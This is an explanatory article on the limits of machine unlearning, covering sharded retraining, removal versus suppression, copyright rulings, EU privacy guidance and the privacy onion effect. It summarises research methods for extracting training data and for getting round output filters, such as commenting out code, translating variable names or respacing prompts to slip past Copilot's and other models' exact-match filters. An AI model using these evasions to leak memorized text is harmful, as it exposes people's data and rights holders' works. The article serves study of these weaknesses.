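# Nicholas Carlini and the limits of machine unlearning as a policy tool

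## What machine unlearning means, and what Carlini has written about it

Machine unlearning is any method meant to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained AI model, or to stop the model from showing chosen knowledge. Work on it began with privacy, for cases where a person asks a company to delete their records after the company has trained a model on them. Lawyers, regulators and AI developers have since looked to it for copyright disputes and for keeping dangerous knowledge out of chatbots. There is serious doubt that it can do these jobs. Some of the evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, and his co-authors, who have spent years showing what models retain from their training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini did not write, sets out these doubts most broadly.

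### Why nobody can look up a record in a model and delete it

A database keeps each record in a place of its own. An administrator who wants to erase a customer finds the row and deletes it, and the other rows stay as they were. A neural network, the kind of model behind image classifiers and chatbots, has no rows. It consists of parameters, which are plain numbers (the largest models have hundreds of billions of them), and training sets all of them together. The procedure starts from random values. It draws a small batch of examples, perhaps 32, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One step looks like this:

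θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, B for the batch, L for the error on that batch, ∇L for the gradient (how the error changes as each parameter changes), and η for the learning rate, a small constant. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

Suppose a record x is in the batch at step 100. Its direct contribution to that step is easy to calculate. But step 101 starts from parameters that x has already shifted, so the gradients at that step and every later one differ from what they would have been without x. Subtracting x's contribution to step 100 from the finished model would leave those indirect effects in place.

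In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give this as one of four reasons why unlearning is hard. Another is randomness in training. The order of the batches varies and parallel hardware adds more variation, so a second run on the same data produces different parameters. Many different parameter settings also fit the same data about equally well, which makes it hard to connect the setting that training reached with any one record. Finally, in 2019 they knew of no work that measured a single record's influence on the parameters of a deep network. Influence functions could trace a prediction back to training examples, but they required heavy computation, and it was not obvious how to turn them into a measure of a record's effect on the parameters.

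After training, x has often been more or less averaged in with the other examples and no longer matters much. But models also memorize particular training examples, sometimes closely enough to reproduce them. On his homepage, Carlini describes how he and his co-authors recovered hundreds of training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, just by querying it. These included personal information and web addresses from leaked emails. So an outsider can sometimes get a record out of a model even though the model's owner cannot point to the parameters that hold it.

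### The original definition

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits two computer scientists, Cao and Yang, with introducing the concept. In their 2015 method, the learning algorithm uses only totals computed over the whole training set, so deleting a record means subtracting its term from each total and updating the model. This works when the totals needed are fixed in advance. Training a neural network requires a new quantity at each step, and that quantity depends on all the earlier results. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that in this setting the method works only if training takes few steps.

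They offered a definition that also fits neural networks. Let D be a dataset without x, and D′ the same dataset with x added. A developer can train on D′ and then unlearn x, or train on D from the start. Because training is random, each route leads to a distribution of possible models, and unlearning succeeds when the two distributions are identical. In other words, after unlearning x, the model should be indistinguishable from one trained without it.

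This standard is strict because it allows x no influence at all. Differential privacy, a technique that sets a bound, written ε, on how much any single record can affect a model, does not meet it. Any ε above zero allows some influence, and with ε at zero the model could not learn from its data.

The definition also means that neither regulators nor anyone else can verify unlearning by comparing parameters, since models trained on the same data may have different parameters and identical parameters may result from different data. For Bourtoule and colleagues, the assurance has to come from carrying out the training procedure correctly. A person who asks for deletion therefore has to rely on the developer to have followed that procedure, and cannot confirm the deletion by examining the model.

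### Retraining from scratch, and training in shards

The most direct procedure is retraining from scratch, which means deleting x from the dataset and training a new model on what is left. This meets the definition by construction, so researchers usually judge other methods against it. But erasure requests keep arriving, and each one would require a full training run. A single run can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this figure in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* to explain why some experiments are infeasible.

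Bourtoule and colleagues found a procedure that requires less computation and still meets the definition exactly, which they call SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the dataset into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information during training, and they classify new inputs by majority vote. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the record.

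If a dataset of 1,000,000 records is split into 20 shards of 50,000, deleting one record requires retraining on at most 49,999 records. Retraining from scratch would require training on all 999,999 remaining records, about 20 times the work.

Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 1,000 records and trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the parameters after each stage. If x is in the last slice, the developer reloads the parameters saved just before that slice was added and repeats only the final stage, roughly 4 percent of the shard's training. If x is in the first slice, no saved parameters predate it, so the developer has to retrain the whole shard. Averaged over all 50 slices, this cuts the shard's retraining by about a third.

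Sharding helps less as deletion requests accumulate. If the developer handles requests in batches, 20 deletions scattered at random will affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average, and 60 will affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

Bourtoule and colleagues tried different numbers of shards, and on complex tasks accuracy fell as the number rose. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the results depended heavily on the difficulty of the task:

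| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up over retraining from scratch | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet loss is large even on a lenient test, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy probably fell because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting each shard's model from one already trained on other data cut the loss to about 2 points, but the guarantee then does not cover that other data.

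*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee holds when deletion requests do not depend on the model's outputs. That condition excludes people who ask for deletion because of something they saw the model produce. Drawing the shards independently, combined with other techniques, extends a guarantee to such requests.

### Why the method cannot be applied afterwards

All of this has to be in place before training starts. A developer who has trained a large language model on the whole dataset has no separate models to retrain. Each update depended on parameters shaped by all the earlier batches, and dividing the dataset into 20 parts afterwards doesn't change those parameters. To get the benefit of shards, the developer would have to discard the model and train 20 new ones, which amounts to retraining from scratch. Cooper and colleagues make this point about Meta's Llama 3 405B,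 and add that such methods are very expensive at the scale of generative AI in any case.

The savings from sharding depend on each record being in only one shard, but Rando and colleagues note that the training sets of generative models contain similar or identical passages in many places. A request to delete a paragraph copied widely across the web could affect every shard, if the developer found all the copies. Perhaps for such reasons, most work on sharding has been on smaller models. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, develops the method for convolutional networks, a standard design for classifying images.

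### From erasure requests to bioweapons

The original definition suited the erasure requests that prompted it. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and privacy laws in California and Canada contain related provisions. An erasure request concerns one person, whose records can in principle be listed. Generative models led to requests of a different kind. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the content of the Harry Potter books, and in 2024 Li and colleagues tried to remove knowledge useful for making bioweapons. Neither target corresponds to a list of records, because a model can learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles, and much of what a bioweapon maker needs is ordinary biology.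 Rando and colleagues argue that this shift from data points to concepts makes it impossible to define success by the influence of a particular record.

The word "unlearning" now covers two aims, removal and suppression. Removal means ensuring that chosen training data have no influence on a model's parameters. Suppression means making a model, or the system around it, less likely to output chosen content, regardless of what the parameters still hold. Bourtoule and colleagues aimed for removal, while most methods for generative models attempt suppression. Cooper and colleagues organize their paper around five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what either kind of method delivers.

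### Carlini's papers

Carlini earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and works on attacks against machine learning systems, mostly to demonstrate security and privacy risks. He spent seven years at Google, first at Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind. He announced in *Career Update* (2025) that he was moving to Anthropic, initially for one year, and he still listed Anthropic as his affiliation in 2026.

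The bibliographies dblp and ML Anthology list a great many papers under his name, nearly all with co-authors. These are the main ones that bear on unlearning:

- *The Secret Sharer* (2019) introduced a way to measure how far a network has memorized rare strings in its training text.
- *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) reported the recovery of training examples from GPT-2.
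- *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) strengthened membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's behavior whether a given example was in its training data.
- *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that removing the records most exposed to a privacy attack leaves others newly exposed.
- *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) found that larger models memorize more, and that repeated passages are at greater risk.
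- *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2023), with Matthew Jagielski as first author, asked how far a model loses early examples as training goes on.
- *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), led by Edoardo Debenedetti and Giorgio Severi, showed that components around a model, such as filters, can leak training data.
- *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), led by Xiangyu Qi, tested protections for open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify.
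- The position paper by Rando and colleagues, which circulated in 2025 and appeared in the proceedings of the ICML conference in 2026, treats unlearning as one of six problems that language models have made harder to define, solve or evaluate.

The position paper and the papers on the onion effect and on safeguards are most directly relevant to unlearning. The others mainly measure what models retain and what attackers can extract from them.

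*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* has 37 authors, and Carlini is not one of them. The paper first appeared in December 2024, its authors revised it in October 2025, and the NeurIPS conference accepted it for its 2025 position paper track. The acknowledgements list him among the people who provided discussion and feedback, and his own position paper cites it for the claim that generative models have changed the nature of unlearning.

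The confusion is easy to understand, because at least five of the 37 have written papers with him: Jagielski, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Katherine Lee, Nicolas Papernot and Andreas Terzis. Choquette-Choo and Papernot also helped to invent the sharding method, an exact way to unlearn, and are now among those warning policymakers not to expect too much of unlearning.

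## Removing training data and suppressing outputs, tested on copyright

Removal and suppression require different methods. Retraining from scratch and training in shards guarantee removal. Other methods adjust the existing model's parameters and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is probably close to a retrained model. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers developed nearly all of these methods for classifiers and similar models, and they do not transfer directly to generative AI.

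Suppression can be written as a probability. Suppose a developer wants to avoid producing pictures of Spiderman, and call the set of such pictures C. The aim is to keep this number low for the prompts that users are likely to try:

P(output is in C | prompt)

Some methods change the model by training it further or editing its parameters. Others change the system around it. An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, an input filter rejects certain prompts, and a system prompt adds the developer's instructions to whatever the user types. Cooper and colleagues doubt that any of these methods should be called unlearning. They compare the methods to alignment techniques, which steer a model toward the behavior its developer wants.

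### The five mismatches

They derive their five mismatches from this difference. The first is that suppression does not remove anything. A filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and further training changes them without excluding the influence of any particular image. If a law requires a developer to remove an image from the training data, the developer cannot comply by suppressing it, however rarely the model outputs the image.

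Removing images from the training data does not necessarily suppress outputs either. It guarantees that the probability above is the same as for a model retrained without those images, but that probability may still be high. A model can learn what Spiderman looks like from photographs of Halloween costumes, and it can generalize from latent information that no single image contains. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form might prevent the model from generating Spiderman, but the model would also lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

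A model also differs from its outputs, which depend on the prompt as well as the parameters. Developers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and looking at what comes out, but a user can supply what the model lacks, for example by describing Spiderman's costume in detail. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Developers have even less control over what people do with an output. A picture of Spiderman may be lawful in a parody but infringe copyright on merchandise, and no unlearning method can distinguish the two cases, because the picture is the same.

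Removal and suppression can both cause unintended damage that is hard to predict. Removing some facts from the training data can change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones, and a filter meant to block Spiderman may also block other superheroes in red and blue.

Some of the five points are stronger objections to unlearning than others. The gap between removal and suppression follows from their definitions, so a better algorithm won't close it. Users' prompts and later conduct limit every technical safeguard, so they are more a reason not to rely on unlearning alone than a reason to reject it. The amount of collateral damage is an empirical question. It varies with the method and could shrink.

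### CommonCanvas and Mickey Mouse

CommonCanvas is a text-to-image model whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which allow reuse on certain conditions. The dataset contains no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. In that respect, CommonCanvas resembles a model that a developer has retrained from scratch after removing Disney's pictures at the company's request.

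Yet Cooper and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", generates an image that resembles him closely enough that a court might find it infringing. The model had learned his appearance from personal photographs, taken at places like Disney World, that the photographers had licensed for reuse. Those licenses do not make Disney's character free to copy.

The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. A critic could also object, correctly, that removal was never complete, since Mickey was still in the dataset. Completing it would take more than deleting Disney's pictures. The developer would have to find every photograph with Mickey in the background or on somebody's T-shirt, and delete pictures that other people were happy to share. Even then, the model might produce a cartoon that looks too much like Mickey, and preventing that might require removing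 other cartoon mice as well.

### Similarity without a formula

Suppression seems better suited to the problem because it applies to the output that a rights holder would complain about. But a filter needs a rule for what to block. US copyright protects expression, such as a particular drawing or paragraph, not the ideas or facts in it. Courts decide whether a later work infringes by asking whether its expression is "substantially similar" to the original's. An algorithm would have to compute a score for any two works and treat scores above some threshold as infringement.

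No function exists that can decide whether an image infringes copyright, because the courts' tests are subjective and vary with the work. Copying a color scheme, for example, may matter for one picture but not for another. Cooper and colleagues add that a technique that suppresses copies of one image of Mickey Mouse may fail on another image of him, let alone on other Disney characters. Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody, depends on facts that are not in the image, including the effect on the market for the original.

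A filter must be able to recognize Spiderman to block him, so its developer will probably have trained it on pictures of him. A company could therefore remove every such picture from the model's training data and still have a system that depends on them, because the filter does.

A filter also protects only the system it belongs to, and the developer of an open-weight model can't make others use one. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use "reconstruction" to mean obtaining a near-exact copy of training data from a model by any means, not just ordinary generation. Anyone who has the parameters can attempt this without a filter.

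### A filter that blocked every exact copy

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested suppression by building a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training text word for word. Carlini, the last of the eight authors, identified weaknesses in this defense, helped to implement it and ran some of the experiments.

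A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens that appears in the training data. If it would, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. Searching hundreds of gigabytes at every step would take too long, so the researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes gives false matches but never misses an item it holds. For a dataset of about 800 gigabytes, the Bloom filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. To save space, the researchers stored only runs that recur in the data, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text.

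They tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. In each test, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 50 with the original. The filter worked as designed, and on average the outputs became much less similar to the training text. But some were still near copies. In these, the model changed a token where the filter forced it to, for example by writing "&" for "and" or misspelling a word, and then continued the memorized passage.

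The researchers also measured how much an exact-match filter would miss. They counted a continuation as a near copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. In the worst case, they found twice as much memorization as when they counted only exact copies. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warned that it probably both overcounts and undercounts. A court would have the same difficulty turning a judgment of similarity into a number.

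GitHub's programming assistant Copilot already had a filter of this sort, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. When the researchers typed the opening of a well-known routine from the game Quake, the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. But when they put a comment mark in front of each line, or translated the variable names into French, Copilot produced the whole routine. They found a related weakness in four large language models, two versions of GPT-3 and two of Google's PaLM. When the researchers doubled the spaces or changed the capitals in prompts from speeches, novels, song lyrics and software licenses, the models often still continued the memorized text, producing copies that an exact-match filter would miss.

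These results are dated, because the models are old, GitHub may have changed its filter since, and a developer today could match text more loosely. The experiments also support a narrower conclusion than the title might suggest. The filter did reduce copying, and Ippolito and colleagues call such defenses necessary but not sufficient. The remaining copies still matter a great deal for copyright, because a song with a few words respelled is substantially similar to the original.

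### Retraining as evidence

Retraining from scratch might also seem useful as a defense in court. A plaintiff has to prove copying, and a defendant who created something similar independently has not infringed. So an AI company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's picture. If the new model still produced the disputed image, the company could argue that the picture cannot have been the cause.

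Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The remaining data may contain other copies of the picture, or works derived from it, as in the case of CommonCanvas, and the plaintiff's work could have shaped the output through them. If the retrained model no longer produces the image, the evidence is a little more convincing but still flawed, because the randomness of training may be the reason. Training many models with and without the picture would help to separate its effect from chance, but this would be enormously expensive for a large model, and hidden copies would remain a problem.

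### What Carlini's papers can show in court

Lawyers on both sides have cited Carlini's work on memorization, and he objects to much of how they interpret it. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) says that his papers support one conclusion, that models sometimes output their training data. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its model is incapable of doing so, and an author cannot assume that a model will reproduce an entire book.

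He gives three reasons for not concluding more. He and his co-authors were looking for personal information such as phone numbers and faces, not for art or literature. They used hostile prompts to find the worst case, which is weak evidence about ordinary use. And they reported only the copies they could confirm, so their figures are minimums. For example, they checked only 1,800 candidates from GPT-2 by hand and found that about 600, a third, were memorized training examples, but some people have cited this result as 600 out of billions.

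A court filing made a similar mistake about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It cited 109 copies among 175 million generated images, or about one in 1.6 million. But the researchers had generated 500 images for each of the 350,000 training images they chose. Carlini says the filing should have divided by 350,000, which gives about one in 3,200. He would not use even this rate in a copyright case, because a search for artworks might have found many more copies. Getty Images cited the same paper to support its own side, although the researchers had found no Getty pictures among the copies.

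Carlini approves of two courts that read the work cautiously. In a case about Copilot, one court gave little weight to a study that did not concern the plaintiffs' code. The other refused to dismiss artists' claims merely because the number of copies was small. He advises lawyers to collect evidence about the model and works in dispute.

Carlini's evidence supports a premise of the case against unlearning, that models can retain works in a recoverable form, but the essay does not mention unlearning. He also declines to say what copyright law should be, saying he has no training in it.

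### Whether the model is itself a copy

Carlini says that memorized data must be encoded somewhere in the parameters. Courts disagree on whether this makes the model a copy in the legal sense.

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. OpenAI had argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts. The court found that two of the models contained the disputed song lyrics, and that the match between lyrics and outputs was too long to be a coincidence, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. A case summary from HLC says the court held that memorization is reproduction even if the model stores the lyrics only as probability values. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them in Germany. The ruling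 is not final, because the case is now before a higher court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

The same regional court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original and still count as copies. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) had listed the Suno case as pending before the same chamber, so the two rulings do not independently confirm each other.

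The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, holding that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon either. In that court's first case on generative AI, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) recommended that the judges treat the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible. Szpunar discussed the trained model only in the part of the opinion on those questions, where he warned that some of his views were provisional.

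American courts have rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, but have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will ask how easily someone can extract the work, and will find a copy only where this is straightforward. They do not much like this outcome as policy. Both co-wrote the unlearning paper, which has 37 authors, and Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these disputes. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) rejects the Munich view more firmly, arguing that a model encodes information about its training data but that this does not make it a legal copy.

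Whether a model counts as a copy determines which kind of unlearning a developer needs. If it does, filtering its outputs leaves the infringing copy in place, and the developer has to remove the work, obtain a license or withdraw the model. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) points out that plaintiffs could then even ask a court to order the copy destroyed. If only outputs can infringe, suppressing them may be enough. Under the test Lemley and Cooper predict, further training that made a work hard to extract might by itself stop the model from counting as a copy.

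### Reasonable best efforts

Since the answer varies with the law and the country, Cooper and colleagues recommend judging each unlearning method against a specific legal requirement. A researcher who says a method helps with copyright should know what copyright forbids and test for that. Cooper and colleagues also doubt that the technology will improve much soon, so they ask judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts. Under that standard, a company might have to remove certain data and suppress related outputs. If it took proper steps and the model still produced something similar, regulators would look at how the company had responded rather than seek massive fines.

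This may make the problem sound harder than it is, since many laws may require only suppression, and then it hardly matters that the parameters still hold the data. The authors partly agree. They write that the parties often care most about suppression, and that researchers who want to influence policy should perhaps concentrate on it. This weakens the case for demanding removal everywhere, though suppression would still have to work well enough to satisfy the relevant law.

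It is also unclear who would apply the lenient standard. Rights holders bring most copyright cases themselves and have little reason to forgive an imperfect effort, and US law allows statutory damages and the destruction of infringing material. Cooper and colleagues leave judges and policymakers to decide what counts as reasonable. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements.

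## Deleting one person's data and the privacy of others

Privacy law comes closer than copyright law to requiring removal in the strict sense, because it gives people rights over the data itself. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions for legal obligations and some research, among other things. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. That is enough time to delete a row from a database, but not to retrain a large model for every request. Cooper and colleagues note that some laws therefore make allowances where deletion would take "disproportionate effort".

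Unlearning researchers often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, but lawyers still dispute this. If it does, reading it to require erasing a whole model at one person's request would probably be extreme, since the model also depends on data from thousands of other people.

In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove certain links from searches for a person's name on its European sites, but did not necessarily require the company to delete the underlying data. Cooper and colleagues compare this to output suppression. The case is a rather weak precedent for AI models because the judges were deciding whether Google had to remove the links worldwide, not whether a company that has trained a model on someone's data can satisfy the law by keeping that data out of the model's outputs.

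### How European regulators treat trained models

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, how to settle that question. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain them by querying it. This must hold for every person in the training data, against any means that people are reasonably likely to use. The opinion cites several papers by Carlini and his co-authors as evidence that such attacks can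 work.

If a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase those data. If that is impossible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. In the opinion, unlearning is only one of several optional safeguards. A company might, for example, let people report that a model has repeated their data, then reproduce the problem and try to fix it with unlearning techniques.

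The EDPB was blunter in July 2026, when it adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. Some sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, may get into a model despite a developer's precautions. The draft tells developers to block such data with output filters and to consider unlearning in the longer term. If an algorithm could one day guarantee deletion, it might replace filters or retraining. The EDPB took comments until 30 October. Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's candor but objects that the draft's requirements do not always reflect it.

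The other draft, on anonymization, would replace the 2014 guidance that the EDPB's opinion told authorities to use. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data could be anonymous for one company and personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Presumably a model could then be anonymous for a customer who can only send it prompts, but not for the developer who holds its parameters.

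### Which data belong to a person

Even a company willing to retrain has to decide what to delete. Deletion laws work best when the data are already recorded under a person's name, such as everything linked to one user account, but web-scale training sets are not organized by person. To find all the pictures of somebody, a developer would need image-recognition tools, which make mistakes.

Even with perfect unlearning tools, someone would have to decide which pictures a deletion request covers. It could cover only portraits of the person who made it, or also family photographs, or every picture with them in the background. Cooper and colleagues see no obvious place to draw the line. A narrow reading leaves some of the person's data in the model, and a broad one deletes pictures of relatives and strangers who did not ask for this.

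Inferences about a person are even harder to delete. Suppose a developer removes everything about a woman and retrains the model. A user then types in her age, address and occupation, and the model correctly guesses that she has diabetes because it learned from data about similar people. The guess used none of her records, so there is nothing left to remove. Whether this violates her rights depends on what the law protects. If her complaint was that the company used her data without consent, retraining has resolved it. But California's regulators treat an inference as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of someone. Cooper and colleagues suggest deleting an inference if the system has stored it, and suppressing the output if the model can draw the inference but has not stored it.

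### Guessing who was in the training data

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini and five co-authors avoided these difficulties. They knew exactly which records to delete, deleted them by retraining from scratch, and then measured what happened to the records that remained.

They measured exposure by membership inference. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients' records, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Researchers also use membership inference as a general measure of privacy, because it is simple and more elaborate attacks build on it.

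Their version, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, works because models tend to behave differently on examples they were trained on. To test whether a target model was trained on a particular image, the attacker first trains many models on random parts of a dataset, so that only some are trained on the image. For each model, the attacker records how far its score for the top category exceeds its score for the runner-up. This gives two bell curves, one for models trained on the image and one for the rest. The attacker then takes the same measurement on the target model and guesses that it was trained on the image if the first curve fits better.

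The curves nearly coincide for a typical picture of a horse, because a model can learn to recognize it from pictures of other horses. They lie further apart for an unusual example, such as a dog labeled as a cat, because a model will rarely answer "cat" unless it has memorized the picture.

### The experiment

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the images, and averaged the attack's success on each image across all the models. This was practical because each model was small enough to train in 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The images most exposed to the attack were mainly unusual or mislabeled. The researchers removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained a new set of models on subsets of the remaining 45,000, and repeated the attack.

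The researchers compared the results at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, where the attack wrongly identifies one in 10,000 images outside the training set as members. Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5 percent of members at this rate, and nearly all of these were among the 5,000 most exposed images. Among the other 45,000, it identified 0.1 percent before the removal and 0.6 percent after it. The researchers had expected this figure to stay the same.

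Overall exposure therefore fell from 150 to 60. But for the images that stayed, it rose from 10 to 60, although nobody had changed them. The researchers found a similar pattern in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 categories.

The new models were never trained on the deleted images, so a poor unlearning method can't explain any of this.

### Why the remaining images became more exposed

The researchers tested four simpler explanations and rejected them all:

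- **Noise.** Some images might have looked safe at first only by chance. But scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both.
- **A smaller dataset.** With fewer images, each might matter more. But removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack's success almost unchanged.
- **Spare capacity.** Without the outliers to memorize, a model might have room to memorize other images. The researchers filled any such room with 5,000 randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100, and this did not protect the remaining images.
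- **Duplicates.** CIFAR-10 contains many near-identical pictures, which can hide one another from the attack. The effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 of them.

They also removed the images 100 at a time, measuring exposure again after each of the 50 rounds, and got almost the same result.

They favor the explanation that being an outlier is relative. An odd picture doesn't stand out much beside even odder ones, but it becomes the outlier when those are removed. They compare this to a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two categories using only the examples closest to it. If someone deletes those examples, the next closest ones determine the boundary. Deep networks work differently, so this is only an analogy.

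A further experiment gives it some support. For each of several target images, the researchers worked out which 25 other images did most to hide it, and calculated the effect of removing just those. They measured the result as the attack's advantage over guessing:

advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1

Coin-flipping gives an advantage of 0, and an attack that is always right gives 1. Each row below is an average over ten images.

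| Target images | What the researchers removed | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose exposure rose most in the main experiment | All 5,000 most exposed images | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| The same ten | 25 images chosen for each target | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 25 images chosen for each target | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe | 25 images chosen for each target | 0.02 | 0.14 |

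For the first group, 25 well-chosen deletions did more than half as much damage as all 5,000. A particular image is therefore shielded by just a few similar but odder pictures. This would also explain why the CIFAR-100 pictures, which were too different from the other images, gave no protection.

The rise from 0.42 to 0.80 means that the attacker's guesses went from 71 percent correct to 90 percent. This is a worst case, because the researchers picked those ten images for showing the largest rises. The figure changed much less for images chosen at random, even when the researchers selected the deletions to expose them.

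### What this means for deletion requests

Honoring one person's deletion request can therefore expose someone else. The researchers suggest that people who learn they are at high risk may be the most likely to ask for deletion, and these are also the people whose removal would expose others. An attacker could exploit this by arranging the deletion of the records that hide a chosen victim. The researchers raise this as a possibility but did not try it on a real service, where an attacker would have to control those records or persuade their owners to withdraw them.

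Ordinary deletion requests may do less harm. Removing 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success, so the danger depends on whether the people who ask for deletion are unusual, which the experiment on image datasets cannot show. The danger is not a reason to refuse requests, since that would mean keeping the most exposed people's data against their wishes to protect everyone else.

Deleting people's data can also make a privacy audit out of date. If a company attacks its own model and finds a record safe, that result applies only to that model and the exact dataset used to train it. The record may no longer be safe after the company deletes other people's data and retrains the model. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a model has unlearned a record, since the attack may succeed later.

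The onion effect complicates the EDPB's test of anonymity. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks a company should test against, and warns that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The onion effect means that this evidence no longer holds when the dataset changes. Because the test protects every individual, a lower average risk does not help a company if a few people have become easy to identify.

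### The same effect in language models

CIFAR-10 classifiers are tiny by current standards and produce only labels. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues looked for the effect in language models. Carlini was not involved, though Jagielski worked on both papers. Because membership inference often fails on language models, the team measured whether a model would output email addresses from its training data.

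Researchers took GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each appearing once. They gave it 25,000 prompts and collected every inserted address it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data and repeated the training from the original GPT-2-XL. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it did produce others that the first model had not. The same prompts stopped producing inserted addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

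Retraining always changes a model somewhat, so Borkar and colleagues also trained five models without deleting anything. Those models revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to being revealed, since the original model gave them higher probabilities than addresses that were never exposed.

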